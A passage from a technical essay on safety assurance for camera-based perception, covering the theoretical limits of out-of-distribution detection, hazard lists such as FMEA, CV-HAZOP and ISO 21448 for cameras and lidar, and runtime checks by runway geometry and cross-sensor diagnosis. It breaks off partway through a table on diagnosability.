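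Le Lan and Dinh add that density depends on how the camera records the image. If a brightness value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its density is the same everywhere. Squaring the value loses no information but makes the density highest near 0. Cameras often apply a similar curve to brightness values. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a suitable lossless change can swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal input without changing the overall distribution. Even a perfect density model therefore can't identify anomalies until someone chooses a representation, and that choice involves assumptions about what matters.

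### What a detector can learn from normal data

A better score might avoid these problems. To study whether any method could work, theorists have treated detection as a learning problem. The learner is trained only on normal examples, then must separate normal from abnormal inputs in a mixture of both. Its error must be close to the lowest possible for every pair of normal and abnormal distributions in some family.

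Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the family contains every pair, because some pairs overlap. If the same image can arise in both normal and abnormal conditions, the best decision depends on how common the abnormal conditions are, and normal data contain no information about that.

They then exclude overlap and find that detection can still be impossible. For the neural-network detectors they analyse, detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but this helps little, because the number of different images a one-megapixel colour camera can produce has about seven million digits. Without a further assumption, any image missing from the training data might be abnormal, so the detector can safely accept only the images in that data.

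Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result and then look for assumptions that would reverse it. They show that even if normal and abnormal inputs do not overlap, no learning rule can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) without further assumptions, where α is the share of abnormal inputs. If 10% of inputs are abnormal, that limit is 9%, compared with an error of 10% from accepting every input.

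Their positive results distinguish a detector that eventually succeeds, given enough normal data, from one whose developers can say in advance how much is enough. Every row below assumes that normal and abnormal inputs do not overlap.

| Further assumption | Does it succeed eventually? | Can developers know in advance how much data they need? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | No |
| Abnormal inputs are more than a known distance τ from normal ones | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum size |
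| The normal or the abnormal density changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| The normal region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| The normal region is convex and the normal data have a density | Yes | No |

In the fixed-distance case, the detector accepts any input within τ of a training example and rejects all others. By assumption, no abnormal input can be that close, so the detector never misses one, and its false alarms decline as the training examples fill the normal region. This reverses the usual guarantee, in which developers know the false alarm rate but not the miss rate.

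The difficulty is the number of examples required. For a single vane reading and a τ of 1 degree, a few dozen well-spaced values cover the whole range. But if normal images filled a ball in 1,000 dimensions, and τ were half the ball's radius, covering it would take at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ examples, or about 10³⁰¹. Real images occupy much less of the space than such a ball, but it is hard to say how much less.

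The region of normal inputs is convex if every point on a straight line between two normal inputs is also normal. The detector can then accept everything between its training examples. The extra condition in the last row excludes distributions that concentrate probability on the region's edge. For instance, if nearly all the normal data lie on a circle, a polygon drawn through any finite number of those points covers almost none of the other normal data.

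### Whether fog and glare meet these conditions

Fog can be so thin that a foggy image barely differs from a clear one. A simple model of a foggy image is a blend of the clear image with white, and a blend with 0.1% white is almost identical to the original. If any fog counts as abnormal, there is no gap between normal and abnormal images. Developers could instead define abnormal as fog thick enough to hide the runway at some stated range, which would create a gap between clear air and dense fog. The theorem would then cover dense fog but not the haze in between, where the network may already make errors.

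Glare can break the condition in another way, because a small change in pixels may greatly change an image's meaning. In a one-megapixel greyscale image, glare that changes each pixel in a 30-by-30 patch by 100 brightness levels moves the image 3,000 units from the original. Brightening the whole image by 5 levels, which should be harmless, moves it 5,000 units. If the patch covers a distant runway, the image with glare is dangerous but closer to the original than the harmless one, so no value of τ separates them correctly.

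The set of ordinary runway images is not convex, even in good weather. Averaging two images that show the runway in different places produces a double exposure with two faint runways. A detector that accepted everything between its training examples would accept that image.

These conditions may be easier to meet in a network's features than in raw pixels. Garov and Chaudhuri mention the features of a suitably trained network as one place where normal and abnormal data may lie apart. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when abnormal images differ clearly from normal ones in both content and style. Images of the inside of a hangar might differ in this way. Fang and colleagues call the theory of cases where abnormal images are closer to normal ones an open question, and these cases seem to include haze and partial glare.

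### Which departures matter

Training on normal data also doesn't settle which departures from normal the detector should be sensitive to. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that, under mild conditions, for any test that reduces an image to a single score, some abnormal distributions produce exactly the same distribution of scores as normal data. A detector with a 5% false alarm rate then catches only 5% of these abnormal inputs, which is no better than rejecting inputs at random. The uniformly brightened average frame in the table is one such case, and Zhang and colleagues construct a similar one in two dimensions. They conclude that researchers have to specify the relevant shifts before they can compare detectors.

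A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows how much it can help to know something about the abnormal data. Normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and abnormal values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the normal data rejects extreme values on both sides and catches about 52% of abnormal values at a false alarm rate of 5%. A detector that rejects only high values catches about 64% at the same false alarm rate, but its designer has to know that abnormal values tend to be high.

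So a detector's designer still needs some description of the abnormal conditions. It can be much looser than an FMEA, such as "at least this far from normal" or "visible in the average brightness", and it may cover conditions nobody has thought of individually. But it is still an assumption about what can go wrong, so it has its own assumption coverage.

Li and colleagues go further and argue that confidence and feature distance measure the wrong thing. A classifier learns whatever separates its training classes, and nothing in its training requires it to learn what separates them from everything else. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and a Mahalanobis detector scored an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random abnormal input a more abnormal score than a random normal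 one, so 0.5 is chance. Similarly, a network trained to tell runways from grass might produce features for a wide taxiway that look just like a runway's.

Confidence can also be low on normal images, because some of them are ambiguous. Li and colleagues found low confidence on photographs showing several kinds of object. They count this as an error because the photographs came from the training distribution. A safety engineer may welcome it, because the network could well be wrong about an ambiguous image.

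Their objection about changes in appearance matters more for the runway camera. Developers design and train the network to give the same output on a wet runway as on a dry one. The better they succeed, the less evidence of water a detector can find in the network's outputs. Li and colleagues advise deciding first whether a system should cope with a shift or flag it. For the runway camera, someone would have to decide this for wet tarmac, low sun and haze individually, which again requires a list.

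### Replies from defenders

The impossibility theorems concern worst cases, and weather isn't adversarial. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do reasonably well on benchmarks because real data have helpful properties and because the tests reflect average cases. This is a good reason to expect a detector to be useful, but a weaker basis for a coverage claim, because the engineer would have to show that the runway camera's unlisted conditions have those properties too.

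Despite their theorem, Zhang and colleagues defend the use of density and attribute its failures to the models. They think it reasonable to assume that photographs of animals and house numbers never overlap. If so, a perfect model of the animal photographs would give every house number a density of zero and detect them all, however the images were represented. But the model would have to be extremely good. Suppose there are a million equally likely normal images and 10,000 abnormal ones, and the model wrongly spreads 1% of the total probability evenly over the abnormal ones. Each abnormal image then has a probability of 1 in a million, slightly more than the 0.99 in a million for each normal image. Yet the model's average log-likelihood on normal data, the usual measure of fit, falls only from about −13.82 to −13.83.

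Other defenders compute more than one score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the theorem of Zhang and colleagues to show that a single score can also confuse two different shifts with each other, so it uses several statistics from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. *The Signal in the Noise* uses a generative model to convert an image to noise, then tests whether the noise values are normally distributed and independent, as they should be. On the toy camera, such a test would reject the brightened average frame, because 1,000 values that all equal 1 do not form a bell curve. It would probably still accept the frame with five pixels of glare.

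Using more scores reduces blind spots but does not remove them, because a handful of numbers can't capture most of what is in an image. Each added score can also raise false alarms. Five detectors that each reject 1% of normal images can together reject up to 5%, and lowering each one's rate to 0.2% makes it miss more anomalies. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a comparison of detectors for reinforcement learning, found that no detector was best for every type of anomaly.

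Developers can also show the network some abnormal images during training. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as abnormal, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like the normal classes. A related method, outlier exposure, trains the network to be uncertain on a set of abnormal images. It improved detection of most new kinds of object, but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. Larger models also helped, although the gains grew slowly with size. Both training methods require someone to choose the abnormal examples, so the claim that no list is needed does not apply to them.

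The most defensible reply is to give up the coverage figure. An engineer can still add a detector to a monitor that already checks for listed failures. This adds false alarms, which can be measured, and probably brings a real benefit, but there is no figure for that benefit to enter in the safety calculation.

A detector could also keep learning in service, where it will eventually encounter conditions that its developers left out. Balachandran studied detectors that collect the most abnormal-looking inputs and score new ones against that collection. When abnormal inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, unusual but normal inputs came to make up more than 90% of the collection. Each wrong addition made others more likely, and AUROC fell by 0.163 on average. Judging additions against a fixed reference set instead kept the wrong ones to about 11% at most.

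Balachandran also proves a limit that no such safeguard can remove. Suppose hazy frames become more common. The weather may have changed at airports where the network works well, or lenses may be getting dirty. If the frames look the same in both cases, a detector without labels has to treat them the same way. Let α be the permitted false alarm rate and π the share of abnormal frames, and suppose the abnormal frames look exactly like the most extreme α of normal ones. A detector that catches a share β of the abnormal frames then rejects β(π + α(1 − π)) of all frames. If the cause was only the weather, all of those are false alarms, so the total cannot exceed α, and

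β ≤ α / (π + α(1 − π))

With 10% false alarms allowed and 5% of frames abnormal, the detector can catch at most 69% of the abnormal frames. To do better, the operator needs labels, for example from staff who check a sample of the hazy frames and inspect the lenses.

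## The view that hazards to cameras and lidar can be listed

Even a detector trained only on normal images needs some description of abnormal conditions. Supporters of this view think engineers should write that description in advance and in detail, using methods safety engineers already use to find hazards. They argue that the causes of misleading images are easier to survey than the countless ways an image can mislead a network. Light leaves a source, passes through the air, strikes an object and goes through a lens onto a chip before the network receives anything, and an analyst can ask what might go wrong at each stage. Developers could then test a network and its monitor on every listed hazard, much as they inject listed faults into a vane's signal.

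### A failure-mode table for a car camera

The most conventional way to start is with the camera itself. Ceccarelli and Secci, in *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications*, applied FMEA to the front camera of a car. They divided it into five components: the lens, the camera body, the image sensor, the Bayer filter (a mosaic of red, green and blue filters over the sensor) and the image signal processor, which turns raw sensor data into a finished picture. They asked how each could fail and what the failure would do to the image, then searched the literature for anything they had missed. Their list has 26 failures, including these:

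| Component | Failure | Effect on the image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lens | Flare | Coloured spots along a line, from sunlight reflecting off the lenses |
| Lens | Condensation | Halos |
| Image sensor | Dead pixels | Defects the size of a pixel |
| Bayer filter | Filter not working | Wrong colours |
| Image signal processor | No noise reduction | Grain |
| Camera body | Electrical overload | Usually no image at all, otherwise almost any alteration |

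A low sun does not fit naturally in an FMEA, but it has a row here because of its effects inside the lens. That row does not cover the long shadows the same sun casts across a runway.

Some causes produce much the same image. A broken vibration-reduction mechanism blurs the picture as poor focus does, and dust on the sensor looks like dirt on the lens, so the team tested only one of each pair. Engineers also shortened the vane's list by grouping causes according to their effect on the signal. Grouping works less well for heat, salt water and electrical overload. Ceccarelli and Secci list all the other failures as possible effects of these, so the entries are about as uninformative as ISO's "incorrect output" for a processor.

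They then wrote software to add the faults to images. They chose 130 configurations, including 10 levels of brightness and 25 of blur, and ran six car-detection networks on street photographs from KITTI, a public driving dataset. They scored the networks by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and falls when a network misses cars or reports cars that are not there.

| Injected fault | Result |
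| --- | --- |
| Banding, or up to 500 dead pixels | In the worst case, a fall from 88% to 84% |
| Flare | Falls from 87% to 60% for one network and from 89% to 57% for another |
| Blur that leaves the cars visible to a person | No network above 60% |
| Colours removed | Below 10% for most networks, but a fall of only about 3% for one |

Few analysts would have ranked the loss of colour among the worst faults, because people easily find cars in black-and-white photographs. Ceccarelli and Secci point out that none of the six networks had trained on images with altered colours. They tested this fault because it was on the list, but only the experiment showed how serious it was, and the severity varied by network.

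They also injected 17 of the configurations into the camera of a simulated self-driving car. They ran each configuration 150 times and did another 150 runs with clean images, for a total of 2,700 runs and about 80 hours of simulated driving. The car had 4 collisions with clean images and 6 with banding. It completed some runs with an entirely black image because it drove straight ahead and nothing was in the way. Arlat and colleagues' advice to sample the activities as well as the faults applies here too, because a test that used only straight, empty roads would make a car that can't see look fairly safe.

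An FMEA normally ranks failures by how likely and how severe they are. Ceccarelli and Secci could not do this because they found no reference data to support credible ratings. Their table therefore lists failure modes without the share of failures each one accounts for, which a coverage calculation also needs. The table also covers only the camera and whatever gets onto or into it, so hazards in the scene, such as worn paint, an unfamiliar marking or a shadow on the runway, need a different method.

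### How CV-HAZOP fills a grid

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, finds hazards by applying guide words such as "no", "more" and "part of" to each parameter of a system. Chemical engineers developed it for industrial plants. For a pipe with the parameter "flow", the guide words prompt an analyst to consider no flow, more flow than intended and flow in reverse. In 2015, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They preferred it to FMEA because it suits systems that analysts know little about at the start, and because guide words help people come up with ideas.

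1. They drew a general model of a vision system. Light travels from a source through a medium, such as air, to one or more objects and on to a camera, which converts it to data for an algorithm. A hazard is anything along the way that causes a loss of information.
2. They divided the model into seven locations: light sources, the medium, a single object, several objects together, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm.
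3. They gave each location parameters, 52 in all. The medium has five: transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles.
4. They chose 17 guide words. Seven are standard in every HAZOP, and the other ten concern space and time, such as "close" and "faster".
5. Several experts separately considered every combination of parameter and guide word. They wrote down what it could mean, what would follow and which hazard might result, then compared and merged their answers.

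The 52 parameters and 17 guide words give a grid of 884 cells. Filling the grid took a year, including meetings, and produced 947 entries. Some combinations sound like nonsense but proved useful. For example, applying "Reverse" to a light source led to the idea of a light source that casts a shadow, such as a mast of airport approach lights on a sunny day.

One of the published entries is for the location "object", the parameter "reflectance" and the guide word "as well as". The experts took this to mean an object with both shiny and dull surfaces, whose highlights can disturb recognition. An analyst working on the runway camera might fill the same cell like this:

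| Meaning | What the camera receives | Possible error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A drying runway has puddles on dull tarmac | Bright patches of reflected sky beside the painted stripes | The box follows the edge of a puddle instead of the edge of the runway |
| Tyre rubber covers part of the shiny paint | White markings with dark gaps | The network fails to recognise the markings and finds no runway |
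| Workers have resurfaced half the width | One dark strip and one pale strip | The box encloses only half the runway |

Each row suggests a test, which is much harder to get from a general worry about "unfamiliar scenes". For example, a developer can render the puddles in a simulator or photograph them at an airport, then measure how often the network fails and how often its monitor detects the failure.

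### Finding gaps in test data

Zendel and colleagues also used the list to check whether existing test images were varied enough. They chose stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing images from two cameras. Six experts went through the 947 entries and judged that 552 did not apply to the task and that they could not assess another 106 from the images alone. They looked for the remaining 289 in three public datasets.

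| Dataset | Image pairs | Listed hazards found | Share of the 289 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (streets) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Most of the hazards found in the three datasets involved too much or too little light, plain surfaces, or one object hiding another. Many effects of the medium, of the sensor, and of several light sources acting together were missing from all three. An algorithm could therefore do well on these tests without facing most of the listed hazards. Each missing entry also serves as a rough specification for a new test image.

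These percentages count every entry equally, however often it occurs, so they don't measure detection coverage. A dataset with only a quarter of the hazards could include nearly all the common ones, or leave out the one that causes most of the failures.

To find out whether the listed hazards matter, the team outlined them in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. In all 18 combinations of algorithm and dataset, the error rate inside the outlines was higher than in the images as a whole, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23. Error rates in randomly placed boxes of the same size were similar to those for the whole image. This is good evidence that the experts listed real difficulties, but the test couldn't identify hazards they left out, because the annotators outlined only hazards already on the list.

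The KITTI results were the most erratic because KITTI's true distances come from a laser scanner, and reflections, transparent objects and very dark materials disturbed the scanner as well. The scanner supplied distances for about 46% of all pixels but only 37% of those in the outlined areas. The same hazards can therefore affect both a camera and the lidar meant to back it up.

### The lidar extension

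Designers often add lidar so that the system can still measure its surroundings when the camera cannot. This works only if the two tend to fail at different times. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, 2023) extended the camera grid to look for shared hazards. It gave the lidar's laser a separate location and added two parameters for how the device combines single distance measurements into one map. Five experts produced 136 entries, each linked to an entry in an existing list for stereo cameras. For example, a very dark object may return no signal, and a lidar pointed at a transparent object may measure whatever is behind it.

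The team then looked for such cases in A2D2, a public driving dataset from Audi. They ran image classifiers on about 41,000 frames to flag three camera hazards: overexposure, underexposure and particles in the air. The classifiers flagged 3,455 frames, and annotators checked the lidar data for each one.

| Camera hazard | Frames flagged | False alarm | Lidar unaffected | Lidar slightly degraded | Lidar badly degraded |
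| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overexposure | 2,691 | 1 | 2,462 | 224 | 4 |
| Particles | 639 | 16 | 197 | 245 | 181 |
| Underexposure | 125 | 31 | 42 | 38 | 14 |
| Total | 3,455 | 48 | 2,701 | 507 | 199 |

Lidar data was degraded in about 21% of the frames with a real camera hazard, but the rate varied widely between hazards. Much of the overexposure was bright sky, where a lidar has nothing to measure. Particles degraded the lidar data in 68% of the real cases, and badly in 29%. Many of the particle cases were spray thrown up by cars on wet motorways. A designer who assumed that camera and lidar fail independently would make the same mistake as one who ignored ice on the vanes.

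The table is limited as evidence in two ways. Nobody checked the lidar data in frames that the classifiers passed, so it is unclear how much more often lidar degrades when the camera does. The search also began with three hazards already on the list, so it could not find a kind of shared failure that was not listed.

In the laboratory, the team put difficult objects about 2.5 metres from a low-cost automotive lidar. An empty acrylic stand returned only 5% of the expected points, and those were on average 1.8 metres too far away, because the lidar had measured parts of the wall behind. Another entry on the list is a bright light that saturates the sensor. Infrared lamps shining on a test object had no noticeable effect, even with more than four times the lidar's power at its wavelength. When the team turned the lamps to face the lidar, gaps appeared in the data. A tester who had tried only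 the first arrangement could have marked this entry as tested without finding the gaps.

### Road hazards from guide words and videos

CV-HAZOP starts from the physics of making an image, while Czarnecki's *Systematizing the Unusual* (2026) starts from what a vehicle may have to recognise on the road. Its method, GOBI, applies guide words such as "exploding", "unsecured" and "misleading" to each item in an ontology (an organised vocabulary of road users, infrastructure, objects and surroundings). For example, "exploding" and "manhole" give an exploding manhole, a hazard that New York's fire department sent crews to nearly 4,000 times between 2009 and 2018.

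Czarnecki then searched for public videos and photographs of each hazard. Dashcam owners tend to share unusual events, so their recordings are a good source of rare hazards. The catalogue now has 347 hazardous conditions, illustrated by 893 videos and 344 images. It includes sun glare and severe fog, which could blind a camera, and many hazards that a camera may record clearly, such as a pressurised water hose across the road. It has 11 entries about manholes, including one for a pedestrian climbing out.

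The initial systematic analysis, done on paper with guide words, found only about 100 of the 347 conditions now in the catalogue, even though GPT-4 and GPT-5 helped to generate candidates. Czarnecki added the rest while finding and analysing recordings, and the catalogue is still growing. The later additions may well be rarer on average, so the first analysis could have captured much more than a third of the risk. Czarnecki warns that the number of recordings of a hazard does not indicate how common it is, so the catalogue cannot be used to estimate that share.

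Czarnecki concludes, "It is impossible to anticipate all possible hazards in advance." On this account, the best designers can achieve is a methodical process for finding and organising hazards during design and operation. They would identify broad categories of hazard and build systems that can handle representative cases from each. This makes a finite list useful even though the possible hazards are open-ended, but it assumes that a network that handles the representative cases will also handle the rest of the category. The infrared lamps are a reason to test that assumption.

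### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, gives lists a formal role. According to ISO (2022), a triggering condition contributes to hazardous behaviour by activating a functional insufficiency, which is either a performance limit or a specification gap. For the runway camera, a low sun would be the triggering condition, and the network's inability to find washed-out markings would be the performance limit. Omitting an unusual style of marking from the specification would be a specification gap. ISO notes that engineers may or may not know about either kind of insufficiency at a given time.

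The earlier version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), sorts scenarios into four areas and sets a goal for three of them.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Area 1: keep or enlarge | Area 2: shrink by improving the system or restricting its use |
| Unknown | Area 4: no goal | Area 3: shrink as far as an acceptable level of effort allows |

Suppose the runway network fails when a low sun shines on wet tarmac, but nobody knows this. The scenario is then in area 3. If a test flight reveals the problem, the scenario moves to area 2. The developers can then retrain the network until it works in those conditions, or forbid its use in them, and either would move the scenario to area 1. A ban works only if the system or the pilot can tell when it applies, so ISO's safety measures include recognising when the system has left its operating domain.

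Hazard lists help most with area 2, the known unsafe scenarios. ISO's 2019 guidance set different targets for known and unknown unsafe scenarios. An analysis that starts from a list of known triggering events can aim to cover every event on it, but a search for unknown events needs a statistical target, with enough evidence to support the claim that they pose no unreasonable risk. Summaries of the 2022 edition describe a similar division. BSI's *Driving safety forward* says validation has to cover the operating environment well enough to discover unknown triggering conditions. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* says the chance of meeting further unknown and unsafe scenarios must be sufficiently low.

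A developer who tested every entry in CV-HAZOP would therefore meet only part of the standard's requirements. The 2022 edition also added a clause on the period after release, with field monitoring as an example, so a manufacturer can add hazards that are discovered only in service.

### A full grid and an incomplete list

The strongest argument for listing hazards is based on the grid. It has 884 cells, so experts can consider every one, and anyone can check that they did. An FMEA offers similar assurance because a reader can see whether the analyst considered every component. But a full grid guarantees only that someone considered each combination.

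A cell has no fixed number of meanings. CV-HAZOP has more entries than cells, and the experts found no meaning for some cells, so others must have several. The runway example has three meanings for "reflectance, as well as", and a pilot could probably add a fourth. The method has no rule for when to stop looking, so the experts stop when they run out of ideas or time. A cell can then look complete even if they missed its most dangerous meaning.

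People also choose the grid's rows and columns, and the lidar team had to add a location and two parameters. Czarnecki's list now has nearly 100 guide words, and new recordings can lead to more. The list includes "unusual" and "surprising", which in a sense cover every hazard nobody has thought of. Any list could include an "unusual object on the runway", but a tester wouldn't know from that entry what to put in front of the camera.

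CV-HAZOP defines hazards as losses of information, which suits glare, fog and dirt but can miss failures of learned perception. A network may fail on a sharp photograph of a runway because it was trained on different markings, even though the photograph has lost no information and a pilot could read it at once. The guide word "other than" might prompt an expert to think of this case, but the expert would need to know what was in the training data, and a general list for all vision systems cannot include that.

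Hazards can also occur together. The 289 relevant to stereo vision form 41,616 pairs and nearly 4 million sets of three. A simulator could test the pairs and perhaps the sets of three, if it renders them realistically, but most hazards also vary in severity. Ceccarelli and Secci needed 25 configurations for blur alone, and they applied their faults one at a time. A network might cope with a low sun on a dry runway and with a wet runway under cloud, but fail when the wet surface reflects the sun into the lens.

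Conventional sensors have combinations of failures too, but engineers can usually neglect most of them because each failure is rare. If two vanes fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in a given hour is one in 10 billion. Conditions that are difficult for a camera are far more common. Suppose the sun is low and straight ahead on 2% of approaches and the runway is wet on 10%. If the two are independent, they coincide on one approach in 500. Fault trees can represent such combinations with AND gates, but an analyst would have to keep many more branches for a camera than for a vane.

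### The reply from conventional practice

Defenders can answer that the failure-mode lists for conventional sensors, such as vanes, have gaps too. Engineers write a methodical list, add to it when something new goes wrong, and certify aircraft in the meantime. If that is good enough for a vane, an incomplete list alone cannot disqualify a camera.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands a provably closed list. It supports a coverage figure less persuasively, because a coverage figure requires an estimate of how much the list leaves out. Vane engineers can get that estimate from service records, and a camera's developers could keep the same kind of record. Retraining the network would change how often each hazard causes an error, but the sun, the rain and the paint would stay the same, so the list should hold up better than the failure rates. A new network could still develop a weakness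 that no earlier one had, and the developers would have to watch for that.

The runway team would also have to decide what counts as listed. If entries were as broad as "unusual object" or "bright light", almost any failure would fit one of them, and the list would look nearly complete whatever happened. The team could avoid this by attaching specific tests to each entry before the system enters service, and counting a failure as unlisted if none of those tests resembled it. Under that rule, glare from a wet runway would count as unlisted if the team had tested low sun only on dry tarmac.

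## The view that wrong outputs can be listed even if their causes cannot

The entry "stuck" in a vane's FMEA covers causes the engineer never thought of, because it describes only the reading. Supporters of this view want to treat a perception network the same way. Nobody can list every scene that might mislead the runway network, but its output is only a box or a few corner positions, which can be wrong in only a few ways. A puddle, a low sun and a half-resurfaced runway can all put the box in the wrong place, and one check on the box might catch all three.

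### A complete list for the runway camera

An analyst can build the list from yes-or-no questions about each image:

```
Did the output arrive before its deadline?
├─ No: late output
└─ Yes: is the runway in view?
   ├─ Yes: did the network report a runway?
   │  ├─ No: missed runway
   │  └─ Yes: is the reported position within tolerance?
   │     ├─ No: wrong position
   │     └─ Yes: correct output
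   └─ No: did the network report a runway?
      ├─ Yes: false runway
      └─ No: correct output
```

Each question has two possible answers, so every output falls into exactly one of the five categories. An output that never arrives counts as late. If the camera freezes while the aircraft keeps moving, the reported position soon becomes wrong. If the network detects a parallel runway instead of the assigned one, the position is also wrong. No new kind of weather or paint can add a sixth category, so in Powell's terms the list has an assumption coverage of 100%.

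A clock can detect only one of the four errors, a late output. The other three depend on where the runway really is, which the aircraft needs the camera to find out. Detecting them therefore requires a check that works without knowing the runway's true position.

The coverage calculation has the same problem. The shares of the failure modes are now certain to add up to 100%, but the detection rate for "wrong position" is an average over all causes of wrong positions, including causes nobody has foreseen. Suppose a check catches 99% of the wrong positions due to glare and 20% of those due to unfamiliar paint. Its overall rate could be anywhere between 20% and 99%, depending on how common each cause is. The complete list therefore helps most when a check works about equally well whatever the cause.

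### Checking the corners against the runway's shape

One such check uses geometry. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, a network predicts where the runway's four corners lie in the image and how uncertain each prediction is. The corners' real positions are known, so the software can find the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the predictions. It then calculates where the corners would appear from there and measures how far the predictions are from those points. The four corners give eight image coordinates, two more than the six unknowns in the aircraft's position and orientation, and this surplus means a poor fit can reveal an error. Satellite navigation receivers use the same idea when they receive more signals than they need to calculate a position.

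In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. A runway of the known length cannot look like that from any plausible position, so the mismatch was large. The team then added an error of the same size to the predictions for all its validation images, and the resulting mismatches were clearly distinct from the ordinary ones. The check would work the same whether glare, paint or a bad training label had caused the error.

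It fails when the errors at the four corners are perfectly correlated, because the wrong corners can then fit a wrong position exactly. Mistaking a parallel runway with the same dimensions for the correct one would have this effect. Its corners form the right shape, and the calculated position is off by the distance between the two runways.

Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate how large an undetected error could be. Their protection level is a limit on the error in position or orientation that holds with a stated probability, even if the geometry check has missed a fault. Without any assumption about faults the limit is infinite, since some errors leave no mismatch. They therefore list the possible combinations of faulty corners, from none to all four. This list is also complete by logic, but the method can only handle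 some of it. With n corners or other reference points and m unknowns, it can detect faults in at most

k ≤ n − m/2

of the points at once. Four corners and six unknowns allow one faulty corner. If another instrument supplies the aircraft's orientation, three unknowns remain and the limit rises to two.

The method treats larger combinations as negligibly rare. To calculate how rare, Bruvik and colleagues assume that corners fail independently and equally often, and they note that neural networks have no calibrated fault rates like those for satellites. The independence assumption greatly affects the result. If each corner is wrong in one image per 1,000 and failures are independent, about 6 images per million have two or more wrong corners. If half of the failures at the far corners instead come from glare that covers both, at least 500 images per million do.

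Another approach is to calculate a region of possible positions and orientations instead of a single estimate. In a simulated landing in *Perception with Guarantees* (2026), this region contained the true position and orientation in every sample. The images were synthetic, however, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would handle glare or dirt that the simulation left out.

### Comparing modules with one another

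Engineers have long diagnosed faults without first describing every possible fault. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) explains consistency-based diagnosis, which Ray Reiter first formalised in logic. The engineer models only how the system behaves when it works, and treats any observation that contradicts the model as evidence of a fault. The diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would explain the contradiction.

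It is hard to write a model that predicts the correct output for every camera image, so researchers look for contradictions they can find without one. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) uses reliability tests on the perception outputs instead of a fault-free reference. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) mostly compares modules with one another, using a method developed in the 1960s to find broken processors in a multiprocessor machine.

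Their diagnostic graph connects each failure mode to the tests that might reveal it. For a list of obstacles, the failure modes are a missing obstacle, a phantom obstacle, a wrong position and a wrong label. They assume that designers know the failure modes, and add that an "unknown failure mode" can always be included. This makes the list complete, but the entry is useful only if some test can reveal it.

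Suppose a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, each with a software module that reports obstacles, and a monitor compares the outputs of every pair of modules. If two modules are wrong in the same way, their outputs will match.

| What is wrong | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Camera | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |
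| Lidar | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Radar | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Camera and lidar, in the same way | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| All three, in the same way | Agree | Agree | Agree |

The monitor looks for the smallest set of failures that explains the results. If only one module is wrong, it always identifies the right one. If the camera and the lidar make the same mistake, the results are identical to those for a faulty radar, so the monitor reports the radar as faulty when it is the only module that works. Flight computers can similarly reject the only working vane when ice freezes the other two.

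A system is κ-diagnosable if the monitor can identify every failure from any set of test results, as long as at most κ failures occur at once. For the three modules, κ is 1. In general, when each test compares two modules, identifying κ faulty ones requires at least 2κ + 1 modules, at least κ tests on each, and a sufficiently well-connected set of tests.

Five modules could be enough to identify two failures, but only with enough tests. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, give the example of five processors in a ring, each testing only the next one. If processor 1 fails, processor 5 reports it. If processor 2 fails as well, no working processor can report it, because only processor 1 tests processor 2. The test results can then be the same as if only processor 1 had failed.

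### The obstacle-detection experiment

Antonante and colleagues tested their 2022 method on Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software, in a driving simulator. They monitored the camera, lidar and radar detectors and the module that fuses their results. The graph had 16 failure modes, 12 for outputs and 4 for modules. It had 18 tests, one for each kind of output failure in each of the six pairs of outputs. The ten scenarios included an overturned truck, a hidden pedestrian and two turkeys, at different times of day and in rain and fog.

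The best method, a probabilistic one that learned how reliable each test was, gave the correct status for 93.30% of all failure modes and 96.72% of those for outputs. These figures are inflated because most failure modes are inactive most of the time. About 85% of the failures it reported were real, and it found about 67% of the failures that occurred. A much simpler rule, raising an alarm whenever any test failed, was better at detecting whether anything was wrong. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 77% for the probabilistic method.

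The guaranteed number of identifiable failures depended entirely on how the tests behave:

| Assumption about a test | Failures the monitor can always identify |
| --- | --- |
| It fails whenever any output it compares is wrong | Up to 5 |
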